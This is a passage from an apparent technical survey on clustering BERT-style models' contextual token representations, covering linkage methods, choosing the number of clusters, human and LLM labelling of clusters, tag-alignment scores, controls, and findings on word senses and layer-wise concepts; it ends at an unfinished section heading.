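The four coefficients determine the linkage, and *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* counts about 20 such algorithms. For single linkage, $\alpha_A=\alpha_B=\tfrac12$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-\tfrac12$. The distance from {1, 2} to 6 is then ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 4, which is the smaller of the two old distances. For average linkage, $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the fractions of the merged cluster's members that come from A and B. The other two coefficients are zero, so the distance is 4.5.

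For Ward's rule, the table must start with squared distances. Murtagh and Legendre found that the "ward" options of two functions in the statistics language R, hclust and agnes, gave different results for the same input. The hclust version needed squared distances, and its tree could be very different with plain ones. Programs also report heights on different scales. Starting from squared distances, the update formula gives twice the merge cost, so the five points would merge at 1, 1, 50 and 193.6. Programs that report the square roots would give 1, 1, 7.1 and 13.9. The scale doesn't affect a cut at a chosen K, but a height threshold copied from another study may be on a different scale.

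Dalvi and colleagues considered single or average linkage as a possible way to avoid the memory requirements of Ward's method, but cautioned that each makes its own assumptions about how the space is structured and how noisy the data are. *To Word Senses and Beyond* tried single, average and complete linkage on BERT's representations of nouns, and average linkage worked best. The study did not test Ward's method, so it doesn't show whether average linkage or Ward's method suits token representations better.

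### What the tree adds

The tree records which clusters are siblings, meaning the algorithm merged them directly with each other, while a flat clustering does not. Dalvi and colleagues describe a cluster of American rock bands whose sibling contains British rock bands, and together they form a cluster of rock bands. The clusters of percentages and sums of money described earlier are also siblings. The study's annotators judged that most of the sibling pairs they saw formed a meaningful larger group.

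Agglomerative clustering also lets a researcher change the level of detail without clustering again. Every cluster at K = 600 is either a cluster from K = 1,000 or a union of several, so labels for the smaller clusters remain useful for the larger ones. Separate k-means runs at K = 600 and K = 1,000 don't guarantee this nesting.

The drawback is that the algorithm can't undo a merge. For the six points with growing gaps, the best three clusters, measured by within-cluster sum of squares, are the pairs {0, 10}, {21, 33} and {46, 60}, with a sum of 220. The best two are {0, 10, 21} and {33, 46, 60}, with a sum of 585.3. No tree can contain both clusterings, because the first joins 21 and 33 and the second separates them. Ward's method joins them, so its sum at K = 2 is 704, about 20% above the best possible.

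Finding the best division of a large dataset is impractical because the only methods guaranteed to find it take exponential time. Murtagh and Legendre therefore regard the sequence of merges as a good heuristic. But a single merge high in the tree is weak evidence that two groups are related in the model, because it may have been only the best option left after earlier merges.

### Choosing the number of clusters

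Dalvi and colleagues chose K = 1,000 clusters by inspection. They took many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens as a sign that K was too low, and many clusters with fewer than five different words as a sign that it was too high.

Both limits depend on the size of the sample. With 210,000 tokens, the average cluster has 1,050 tokens at K = 200, 210 at K = 1,000 and about 130 at K = 1,600. The average at K = 200 is already over the upper limit. A study with ten times as many tokens would have an average of 2,100 at K = 1,000. K = 1,000 is therefore a reasonable setting for samples of about 210,000 tokens, and it doesn't mean that BERT has about 1,000 concepts.

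They also tried two standard methods, the elbow and the silhouette, but found the results unreliable. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) describe the problems they had with the same methods in a study of seven models.

The elbow method plots the within-cluster sum of squares against K. Adding clusters always reduces this sum, but the reductions should become much smaller once K exceeds the number of real groups, leaving a bend in the curve. For the five points, the values are 122.8 at K = 1, 26 at K = 2, 1 at K = 3 and 0.5 at K = 4. The curve is nearly flat after K = 3, which suggests three clusters, but the largest drop by far is from K = 1 to K = 2, so one could also argue for two.

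Sajjad and colleagues found no bend in the sum, which kept falling as K grew. Using it to choose K produced many clusters with fewer than five words. Such small clusters can make a clustering look better than it is. For example, a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match with the label "adjective", though a match based on two words means very little.

The silhouette method scores each point separately. If $a$ is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

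$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A point that is alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The method chooses the K with the highest average score. In the five-point example, the point 1 has $a=1$ and $b=5.5$ at K = 3, so it scores 0.82. The average over all five points is 0.52 at K = 2, 0.64 at K = 3, and 0.31 at K = 4, so the method chooses three clusters. On the language models' representations, the best score was at K = 10, which is far too coarse to separate rock bands from other names.

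These failures make sense if the data have structure at several scales. For example, the points 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20 and 21 form four pairs, and the pairs form two groups of four. The within-cluster sum of squares is 546 at K = 1, then 34, 18, 2 and 1.5 for K = 2 to 5. If the plot starts at K = 1, the first drop is much larger than the others and the bend is at K = 2, but if it starts at K = 2, the bend is at K = 4. The average silhouette is 0.81 at K = 2 and 0.75 at K = 4, so choosing the highest silhouette gives the two larger groups, although the pairs are just as real.

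Words probably form similar hierarchies. A footballer's surname is also an athlete's name, a person's name, a proper noun and a noun, and any of these levels could be the right one, depending on the question. With many such hierarchies of different depths, the bends may blur into a smooth curve, while the silhouette score is higher for a few broad, well-separated groups. This could plausibly explain both results, but the two BERT studies do not test it.

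The elbow method has problems even on simple data. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows that the curve looks much the same for three well-separated clusters, evenly spread points and a single bell-shaped cloud. On a dataset he generated from 25 groups, formulas for locating the elbow gave estimates from 3 to 38 clusters, and some estimates changed when he extended the range of K. The silhouette gave 21 because it left touching groups joined. His argument concerns k-means, but the elbow plot for Ward's method shows the same sum of squares.

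Schubert also found two sensible answers for that dataset. Going from 7 to 8 clusters brought the largest structural improvement, while 25 gave the finest division. He recommends other criteria, including the variance ratio criterion, which Calinski and Harabasz proposed in 1974:

$$\mathrm{VRC}(K)=\frac{(S_1-S_K)/(K-1)}{S_K/(n-K)}$$

Here $S_K$ is the within-cluster sum of squares with K clusters and $n$ is the number of points. For the five points, the criterion is 11.2 at K = 2, 121.8 at K = 3 and 81.5 at K = 4. It recovered the 25 groups in Schubert's test. It might do better than the elbow on token representations, but it would still return a single K where several may be useful. Schubert concludes that cluster analysis has no optimal solution.

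Sajjad and colleagues tried values of K from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and also settled on 1,000. Later work has treated 600 as adequate, and the earlier study offers some support for this. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their main analysis, which counted how many clusters in each layer matched various human-defined categories, with 600 clusters and found largely the same trends across layers.

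That is good evidence that the trends don't depend on the exact K, but weaker evidence that the individual clusters don't. Going from 1,000 to 600 clusters in the same tree takes 400 merges, which leave between 200 and 599 of the original clusters unchanged. A claim about which layers contain grammatical categories can still hold after these merges, but a claim that BERT distinguishes American from British rock bands may not. Someone making the second kind of claim should check over what range of K the cluster persists.

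### Cutting at a distance

With a distance limit, the alternative to choosing K mentioned earlier, the number of clusters depends on the data. *To Word Senses and Beyond* used such a limit to cluster 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, stopping when the next merge would exceed the threshold

$$\tau=\mathrm{avg}(d)-\nu\cdot\mathrm{std}(d)$$

where $d$ stands for the distances between the items to cluster and $\nu$ is a number that the researcher chooses. In the five-point example, the ten pairwise distances have an average of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 4.2. With average linkage, $\nu=1$ gives a threshold of 2.4 and three clusters, while $\nu=0$ gives 6.6 and two clusters.

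The formula adjusts to the scale of the activations, so a value of $\nu$ is more likely to work for another layer or model than a fixed distance is. The study tried values of $\nu$ from −4 to 8 and kept the ones that best reproduced human sense labels for a tenth of the concepts. When it clustered all the nouns' occurrences together, the best value was 3.5, so only very close groups merged. Without labels, a researcher would have to choose $\nu$ by inspection, as with K.

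A flexible number of clusters does not necessarily track the number of meanings. When the study clustered each noun's occurrences separately, the number of clusters per noun had almost no correlation (0.04) with its number of labelled senses. When it clustered all the nouns together, the correlation rose to 0.53. This may be because a threshold based on one word's distances adjusts to that word's spread, so minor variations in a word with a single sense can look as large as the differences between two senses. Clustering many words together provides a common scale.

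## Labelling clusters and scoring a clustering

Clustering produces unlabelled lists of tokens, whatever the value of K. To find out what the tokens in a list have in common, researchers ask people or a language model, or compare the list with linguistic tags such as "noun" and "verb". They can also use the tags to give a whole clustering a single score, which is convenient for comparing algorithms. However, the score depends on more than the quality of the clusters.

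### Human annotators

For the BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues randomly picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer and gave them to three annotators. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, alongside the sentences the words came from. They first answered "Is the cluster meaningful?" and then, if the cluster had a sibling in the tree, "Can the two clusters be combined to form a meaningful group?" They could answer yes, no, or "don't know or can't judge".

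After answering yes, the annotator either wrote a label that ran from general to specific, such as *semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey*, or reused one from an earlier round. A consolidation step settled disagreements. In total, 243 clusters (87%) and 142 of 187 sibling pairs (76%) counted as meaningful. Of the 174 different labels, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. The imbalance is weaker evidence about BERT than it seems, because the instructions told annotators to look for shared meaning first and syntax second.

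Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second, both "substantial" by a common convention. The first question had the lower kappa despite higher raw agreement (92% against 82%) because nearly all its answers were yes, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 79% for the first question and 50% for the second.

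Both kappas probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another. The paper's appendix shows that each kappa is the average of three comparisons, one per annotator, between that annotator's answers and the consolidated answers they helped produce. If two annotators each differ from the consolidated answers on 8% of clusters, they can differ from each other on up to 16%. The kappas also cover only the yes-or-no judgements, so two people who both call a cluster meaningful count as agreeing even if they have different meanings in mind.

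*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform and mentions six linguists, while the BERT study mentions three annotators. Both can be true if three of the six judged each cluster. The platform also suggests labels by automatically matching clusters with linguistic tags. This saves work, but if the BERT annotators saw the suggestions, some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion.

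### Labels from a language model

People labelled only BERT's last layer because annotation is expensive. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label clusters and asked people to judge the labels. The judges found 90.7% of the labels acceptable and 75.1% of those accurate, so about 68% of all labels met both criteria. Agreement between judges (kappa) was 0.71 for acceptability but only 0.34 for accuracy, so the accuracy figure is much less certain.

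ChatGPT also labelled 21 of 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable. These labels may describe patterns that the annotators missed, or they may be plausible names for words with nothing in common, and only a further test could distinguish the two. In either case, a label from a model that rarely declines to answer is weak evidence that a cluster means anything.

The wording of the prompt can make this worse. Yu and colleagues ask a language model whether a highlighted word has any semantic, structural, lexical or topical relation to the words in a cluster. They then ask for a summary of the most prominent relation, which assumes that there is one. The prompt in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) includes example sentences and the studied model's next-token predictions. For late layers, it tells the labeller to weight those predictions heavily, so a cluster's name may describe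 the coming output instead of what the input tokens share. That study does not give the names to its classifiers, so a bad name cannot affect their results.

One way to test a label is to check whether the cluster's members fit it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which groups tokens by a measurement other than activations, checks 30 random members of each of 12 clusters. More than 90% fit the label in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fit in only one. But this check cannot detect a label that is too broad. The label "rock bands" would fit every member of BERT's cluster of American rock bands, but it would also fit every member of the related cluster of British rock bands.

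*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) tests whether people can match a label to the right cluster, which is hard if the label is too broad. For 50 clusters of botany papers, two annotators made the same choice 38 times. This figure measures only their agreement, since both could have chosen the same wrong match. Singh et al. (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, score each explanation for reliability. They first tried their method on artificial modules with known explanations, which it often recovered. Researchers could do the same for clusters by mixing in a few they built themselves, such as a list of month names.

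A label can also fit the text it came from but fail on other text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences. The study used features whose machine-written labels described a meaning or topic and which responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Such features should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to respond to the Serbian versions up to four times as often as to rewordings within English, and they missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script.

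The factor of four is an upper bound, because choosing features that respond to the English originals gives English rewordings an advantage. The difference between the scripts does not have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. Karne did not study clusters, but the BERT labels have a similar limit. They come from English news and may not fit the same region of the space when the text is a recipe or a legal contract.

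### Matching clusters to tags

Tags are the easiest way to label clusters in many layers and models. Dalvi and colleagues tagged every token in their news sample and assigned a tag to a cluster if at least 90% of its tokens had that tag. Sajjad and colleagues give the same rule in their study of seven models, but their printed formula divides by the number of words with the tag instead of the number of words in the cluster. Someone who implemented the formula as printed would accept a noun cluster only if it contained at least 90% of all nouns.

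Hawasly and colleagues turned this kind of matching into a score for a whole clustering. Let $E$ be the set of clusters, $H$ the set of tags, and $p(C,T)$ the share of words in cluster $C$ that carry tag $T$. With a threshold $\theta$, the score is

$$\lambda_\theta=\frac12\cdot\frac{|\{C\in E:\ p(C,T)\ge\theta\ \text{for some}\ T\}|}{|E|}+\frac12\cdot\frac{|\{T\in H:\ p(C,T)\ge\theta\ \text{for some}\ C\}|}{|H|}$$

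The first fraction is alignment, the share of clusters that match a tag. The second is coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. Hawasly and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.95 and accept only clusters with more than five different words.

Suppose there are three tags (noun, verb and number) and five clusters:

| Cluster | Most common tag | Its share | Match at θ = 0.95 | Match at θ = 0.90 |
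|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noun | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 2 | noun | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| 3 | verb | 0.90 | no | yes |
| 4 | number | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| 5 | mixed | 0.50 | no | no |

At $\theta=0.95$, three of the five clusters match a tag, so alignment is 60%. They match only two of the three tags, noun and number, so coverage is 67%. The score is the average of the two, 0.63. At $\theta=0.90$, the verb cluster also matches, so alignment rises to 80%, coverage to 100% and the score to 0.90.

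One cluster makes this much difference because there are only five. With 600 clusters, any one has little effect, and Hawasly and colleagues report that their patterns hold at higher and lower thresholds. Purity, the share of all items that carry the most common label in their cluster, needs no threshold. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses it for groups of sparse autoencoder features. If the five clusters have 100 tokens each, purity is 0.87. If the mixed cluster grows to 600 tokens, purity drops to 0.68, but the score of Hawasly and colleagues stays at 0.63 because it counts clusters, not tokens.

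A tag can also be covered by a cluster that contains only a few of its words, because the formula for coverage divides by the size of the cluster. One small cluster of nouns is enough to cover "noun", even if every other noun is in a mixed cluster. Some tags, though, are nearly impossible to cover. One of the 48 part-of-speech tags applies only to the word "to", but a cluster needs at least six different words to count. The full list from combinatory categorial grammar has 1,272 tags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When every token has a single tag, each cluster can match only one tag, so 600 clusters could cover at most 47% of the list. Coverage is therefore not comparable between sets of tags.

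### What else changes the score

Smaller clusters tend to be purer, so alignment tends to rise with K. Splitting the mixed cluster in the example into pure nouns and pure verbs would raise alignment at $\theta=0.95$ from 60% to 83% and the score from 0.63 to 0.92. Overall purity never falls when a cluster splits, because the most common tag in each new cluster covers at least as many of its tokens as the old majority tag does. Alignment can occasionally fall. A cluster of 95 nouns and 5 verbs matches at 0.95, but if it splits into one cluster of 90 nouns and another of 5 nouns and 5 verbs, only the first matches.

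The minimum of six different words keeps tiny clusters from inflating the alignment. Clusters below the minimum apparently stay in the total and count as failures, since the published alignment percentages are all multiples of 1/600, allowing for rounding. A cluster containing only a thousand occurrences of "the" would then lower the alignment, however pure it is. Because the number of such clusters can differ between algorithms, a fair comparison needs the same K, text and tags, and should also report how many clusters fell below the minimum.

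A cluster that matches no tag may still reflect a real distinction. People found 87% of the sampled BERT clusters meaningful, but part-of-speech tags, which matched more clusters than any other set of tags, matched only 30%. When Dalvi and colleagues merged these tags into nine broad ones, they matched 50% of the same clusters. A cluster containing several forms of the same verbs, for example, matches no tag until all verb forms share one. Alignment depends on how fine the tags are as well as on what the model distinguishes.

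A label can also match a cluster without capturing what distinguishes it. BERT's two clusters of decimal numbers, percentages and sums of money, both match "cardinal number". Both count as successes in the score, and they would even if the algorithm had split the decimals at random.

The tags may be wrong. Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues had no human tags for their news text, so they tagged it with classifiers built from BERT. In the seven-model study, the classifiers were about 97% accurate for parts of speech and 95% for categorial grammar on test sentences from the tagging datasets. If errors were random, a pure cluster of 200 tokens would have six or seven wrong part-of-speech tags and would easily pass the 90% threshold that both studies used. With a 95% threshold, it would fail about 7% of the time, and a pure categorial-grammar cluster would fail about half the time.

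Real errors are probably concentrated in unusual words, and so in particular clusters, rather than spread at random. Since the classifiers come from BERT, a word that BERT represents misleadingly may also get both the wrong neighbours and the wrong tag, which would count as a match. Hawasly and colleagues avoided these problems by clustering text that people had tagged.

Hawasly and colleagues' solution has a drawback. They fine-tuned each BERT-type model on the tags they later used for scoring, and clustered the same sentences they had used for fine-tuning. This training pushes tokens with the same tag together, so the score largely measures how well an algorithm recovers groups that the researchers had just taught the model. They acknowledge this and say they fine-tuned only to compare algorithms, and that the best one can then be used on any pretrained model.

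The algorithm that works best on a fine-tuned model might not work best on the original, because fine-tuning may make groups more compact, which suits k-means. When k-means was applied to Llama-2 without fine-tuning, alignment in layer 20 was 27.5%, compared with 68.3% in the last layer of fine-tuned BERT, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Controls

A careful study would compare its clusters with several simpler alternatives. The main studies included only some of these comparisons:

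| Control | Dalvi and colleagues, 2022 | Sajjad and colleagues, 2022 | Hawasly and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of the same sizes | None described | None described | None described |
| Untrained model | None described | None described | None described |
| Static word vectors | BERT's embedding layer | Embedding layers | Llama-2's embedding layer |
| Repeated runs | None described | None described | 10 starts, variation not given |
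| Other text | Classifier tested on held-out 10% | Second sample of the same news | None described |

Shuffling the cluster labels among the tokens produces random groups of the same sizes, which serve as a control. For alignment, this control is easy to pass. If 30% of tokens are nouns, the chance that six random tokens are all nouns is $0.3^6$, or 0.07%, and for groups of several hundred the chance of a match is negligible. The control matters much more for labels from people and language models. The BERT annotators found 87% of clusters meaningful, but nobody knows how many random word lists they would have accepted. The 87% would be strong evidence of structure if they had accepted 10% of random lists, but weak evidence if they had accepted 70%.

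There are good examples of such a control. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), which uses vocabulary clusters in a language model, includes a version that assigns words to clusters at random and keeps the rest of the set-up the same. Mousi and colleagues reported a related comparison for probes trained on their labels, called selectivity, which is how much better a probe does on the real labels than on random ones.

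Some clusters in an untrained model could group words by spelling, even though the model's weights are random. All occurrences of a word start from the same vector, apart from their position, and words that share a piece start from partly the same numbers. Sajjad and colleagues found many clusters of words with shared letter sequences in the lower layers and attributed them to the way the models split words into pieces. Clustering an untrained copy would show how many of these clusters appear without training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives a reason to check, although it concerns sparse autoencoders.

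Static word vectors give each word the same vector in every sentence. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so clusters of static vectors may already match many tags, and only the improvement over them is evidence about context. The embedding layer is a rough substitute for static vectors, and both 2022 studies included it. They found more matches with parts of speech in the higher layers than in the embedding layer, but fewer matches with categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The higher layers therefore seem to add information that their part-of-speech clusters depend on but many of the WordNet clusters don't need.

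K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, so separate runs can give different clusters. Hawasly and colleagues used 10 starts, but the standard software they used keeps only the run with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares, which gives no idea of the variation. To measure it, one can count the pairs of tokens that two clusterings put together. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of such pairs in each clustering, $S$ the number of pairs together in both, and $N$ the number of all possible pairs. The adjusted Rand index is

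$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{(A+B)/2-AB/N}$$

The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the six tokens in the earlier table, suppose one run groups the tokens into river words, money words and verbs, and another puts *lender* with the river words, leaving the money *bank* in a cluster of its own. Then $A=3$, $B=4$, $S=2$ and $N=15$, so the index is 0.44. The two runs agree on 12 of the 15 pairs, or 80%, but mostly because any clustering into small groups separates most pairs.

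*Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports this index for five runs of k-means on GPT-2's static word vectors. Agreement fell as the number of clusters grew but stayed far above zero. A claim about one small cluster out of 1,000 therefore needs this check more than a claim about a few large ones. Agglomerative clustering has no random start and, apart from ties, gives the same tree every time on the same data, so testing its stability requires different data.

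Sajjad and colleagues drew a second sample, of words that occur 2 to 10 times, from the same news collection and found largely the same trends across layers. They attributed slight changes in the patterns for WordNet and LIWC, a set of word lists for psychological research, to the larger number of proper nouns. Like their check with 600 clusters, this is evidence about the trends and not about individual clusters, and it is limited to news.

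Dalvi and colleagues came closest to testing individual clusters. They trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple model that predicts the cluster from the token's vector, on 90% of their annotated data. On the remaining 10%, its precision was 75%, so about one in four of its assignments was wrong. They then applied it to 2 million new sentences, keeping only assignments with a predicted probability of at least 0.97. The 75% precision shows that a classifier can partly learn the regions the clusters occupy. It does not show whether clustering new text would produce the same groups, because the held-out tokens were included in the original clustering.

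## What clusters of words in context reveal

Most of what researchers have learned by clustering words in context concerns BERT and similar models from 2018 to 2020, which are tiny by 2026 standards. It is unclear how many of the findings hold for larger models.

### Word senses

If BERT's vectors reflect context, an ambiguous word's vectors should group by meaning. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, built a tool to look for such groups. The user types a word, and the tool finds 1,000 sentences containing it in the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. It runs them through BERT-base, takes the word's vector in each sentence from a layer the user chooses, and plots the vectors as points on a map. For "die", the map has three well-separated groups, each with its own meaning. Within one group, a point's position is related to how many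 people die in the sentence.

The tool draws its maps with UMAP, a method that reduces high-dimensional vectors to two or three dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. People identify the groups by looking at the map, without a clustering algorithm. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which also uses UMAP, warns that the method can show misleading clusters if it considers too few neighbours.

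Coenen and colleagues also measured how well BERT's vectors separate word senses. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the senses of words, and averaged BERT's vectors for each of 33,362 senses. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. This is good evidence that different senses occupy different regions of the space. But the method started from labelled senses, so it doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would find the senses without labels.

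Coenen and colleagues also suggested that information about word senses may occupy a small part of the space. A trained projection that reduced each vector from 768 numbers to 128 kept accuracy at 71.2%. But a random projection of the same size reached 69.6%, so the result is weak evidence for a special subspace.

*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) does the harder task of finding senses without labels, and also looks for meanings that different nouns share. It first clusters the occurrences of each noun separately and averages the vectors in each cluster. It then clusters these averages across all the nouns. For example, "trial" can mean a court case or a test of skill, and the second step can group the skill sense with "test" while keeping the court sense separate.

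The study compared the resulting groups with human labels that assign the nouns' occurrences to 3,855 WordNet concepts. Its F1 score has low precision if the clusters group nouns that share no concept, and low recall if they separate nouns that do share one:

| Method | All concepts | Concepts expressed by two or more nouns |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per noun, ignoring context | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Each noun separately, k-means | 0.71 | 0.49 |
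| Each noun separately, agglomerative | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All nouns at once, agglomerative | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Two steps, agglomerative | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The scores for all concepts are a poor test of whether a method finds shared meanings, because 88% of the concepts occur with only one noun in this text. A method that never groups different nouns therefore still scores well. For the other 12%, clustering across nouns raises the score from about 0.50 to 0.62. The two-step method does no better on these than clustering everything at once, but it makes fewer false groupings overall.

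The researchers also checked 123 of the two-step method's clusters that contained at least two nouns. By their percentages, about 76 consisted of synonyms or near-synonyms, such as "necessity" and "need" or "duty" and "task". About 42 contained related words, such as "dirt", "sand" and "mud", and only about five made no sense. Related words can include opposites, such as "man" and "woman". This is a common problem with such clusters, because words that occur in similar contexts can be grouped together even if their meanings differ in an important way.

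Comparing a noun with other nouns also helped a little to separate its senses. The agglomerative method scored 0.77 for senses when it clustered each noun alone and 0.80 when it also used the other nouns, even though the researchers had tuned only the first version for this task.

The clusters performed much worse on new text. The study used them to decide whether a noun has the same sense in two sentences. It assigned each occurrence to the nearest cluster average and treated the senses as the same if both went to the same cluster. This method was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar method built from all of Wikipedia reached 61.9%, so the small amount of text is probably not the main reason for the low accuracy. Clusters that match dictionary senses fairly well on the text they came from may still be too unreliable to decide individual cases.

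### The concepts in BERT's last layer

The 2022 BERT study covered many more kinds of words. Annotators judged most of the last-layer clusters and sibling pairs they saw to be meaningful. Their labels are much finer than standard linguistic categories and include land animals, sea animals, wine, guns, medical conditions, the 18th and 19th centuries, and numbers between one hundred and five hundred. A standard tagger would mark a name only as a person, but BERT has separate clusters for baseball players, footballers and actors.

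These labels depend on the text as well as the model. Of the 152 semantic labels, 29 give a place of origin, such as Sweden or Polynesia, and 16 concern sport, as one would expect from a sample of rare words in the news.

The words in many clusters share several properties. One cluster contains superlative adjectives that all end in "-est", and another contains people's names that all come first in their sentences. This makes it hard to tell which property caused the grouping. The superlatives share an ending, a grammatical form and probably a typical position in a phrase, and the cluster would look the same whichever of these shaped BERT's representations.

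A label can match a cluster without explaining why BERT grouped those words. Letter case matched 23% of the last-layer clusters, more than any other set of labels except parts of speech. But more than 98% of the letter-case clusters that Sajjad and colleagues examined consisted of names of people, places, organisations and the like, which English capitalises anyway. BERT may therefore have grouped these words because they are names, not because they start with a capital.

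Dalvi and colleagues sorted the clusters that matched no label into three types. Some mix closely related categories, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants, and can match only broader labels. Others have an obvious theme that no label covers, such as compound words. The rest appear to have no theme.

The study also found clusters that may reflect social bias. One contains "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned to associate these jobs with women, since the sentences often don't mention anyone's gender. One, for example, praises welfare staff for "good housekeeping", meaning careful administration.

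The association is plausible, but this cluster is limited evidence for it. "Maid" normally refers to a woman, and all of these words also relate to home and family. In the sentence about welfare staff, BERT may have failed to capture the figurative meaning. A better test would compare the vectors and the model's predictions for pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "he worked as a nanny" and "she worked as a nanny".

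The study's other example is stronger. In a list of footballers who received bookings, "Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev", BERT's vector for "Musa" fell in a cluster of names from the Arab region. Nothing in the sentence indicates where he is from. He is probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for CSKA Moscow with the other three, and if so, the cluster is wrong about him. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for deciding on loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The cluster shows that BERT's vectors contain information such a system could misuse, but it doesn't show that any system does.

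They used the same kind of cluster to look for specialised neurons. A classifier needed 19 output coordinates to recognise Muslim names but 74 to recognise people's names in general. This suggests that narrow categories can be easier to locate, but the two tests also used different data. The test on Muslim names used an equal number of random counterexamples, while the test on people's names used a standard dataset with many other labels.

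### From lower to higher layers

People labelled only the last layer, so comparisons between layers rely on automatic matching with existing labels. Dalvi and colleagues found these patterns in BERT:

| Type of label | Matches in last layer, out of 1,000 clusters | Where matches are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | 20 | Embedding layer |
| Shared suffix | 5 | Lower-middle layers |
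| Letter case | 229 | Higher layers |
| Part of speech | 297 | Middle and higher layers |
| Semantic tag | 96 | Middle and higher layers |
| Categorial grammar | 87 | Middle and higher layers |
| Type of phrase | 63 | Middle and higher layers |
| WordNet category | 39 | Embedding and lower layers |
| LIWC category | 15 | Embedding and lower layers |
| First word of sentence | 35 | Last layers |

The study's abstract is only partly right to describe this as a change from shallow lexical concepts in the lower layers to semantic relations in the higher ones. WordNet and LIWC group words by meaning, yet their categories match the clusters best in the lower layers. In layers 1 to 3, for example, Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of words for emotions, work and directions in space.

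Sajjad and colleagues offer a better explanation. WordNet and LIWC categorise a word regardless of its sentence, while parts of speech and semantic tags depend on how the sentence uses it. The main change is therefore from properties that a word always has to properties it has in a particular sentence, and both kinds include aspects of meaning.

The result for first words is harder to explain. Every token's starting vector reflects its position, but no cluster in the embedding layer consists of first words. Differences between word pieces may be much larger than differences between positions, and so dominate the distances between vectors. Later layers might make the start of a sentence more prominent because it is useful for prediction, but the study did not test this.

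### Comparing seven models

In their 2022 comparison, Sajjad and colleagues clustered ten occurrences each of 25,000 English words in seven 12-layer models. For the five English models, the share of clusters that matched at least one existing label, averaged across layers, ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 51.6% in ALBERT. It was much higher for the two multilingual models, at 66.0% for multilingual BERT and 72.4% for XLM-RoBERTa.

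One suggested explanation for the multilingual models' higher match totals is that learning many languages is a harder task and makes a model learn more about language. The totals are weak evidence for this because many of the extra matches concern spelling. A shared suffix matched 25% of the clusters in XLM-RoBERTa but only 1% in the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals. The multilingual models split English words into more and smaller pieces because their vocabulary has to cover many languages, and words that share a piece then cluster together.

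The results for parts of speech support the suggestion better. In multilingual BERT's best layer, 38.9% of clusters matched a part of speech, well above the figure for the version of BERT that ignores capitals. Spelling could still explain some of this, since English adverbs often end in "-ly" and many verb forms in "-ing". But clusters matched letter sequences most often in the lower layers and parts of speech most often in the higher ones, so spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

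Since all the text was English, the comparison doesn't show whether multilingual models put the English "dog" and the Spanish "perro" in the same cluster. Finding out would require clustering text from several languages together.

A higher match with human labels also doesn't necessarily mean a better model. XLNet had the lowest match of the seven but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Most of the models showed similar changes from layer to layer, with grammatical labels matching best in about layers 8 to 10. ALBERT changed much less with depth, as expected, since it uses the same weights in every layer. In XLNet and multilingual BERT, grammatical matches fell sharply in the last layers, while they fell less in BERT. Comparing only the last layers could therefore make models seem to contain different information when the same information is just in different layers.

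Between 27.6% and 56.4% of clusters matched no single label. Sajjad and colleagues could explain most of these by combining up to three labels. One such cluster contains countries and related adjectives. But combining labels makes a match much easier, so these matches do not show that the models distinguish words by those combinations.

### What fine-tuning changes

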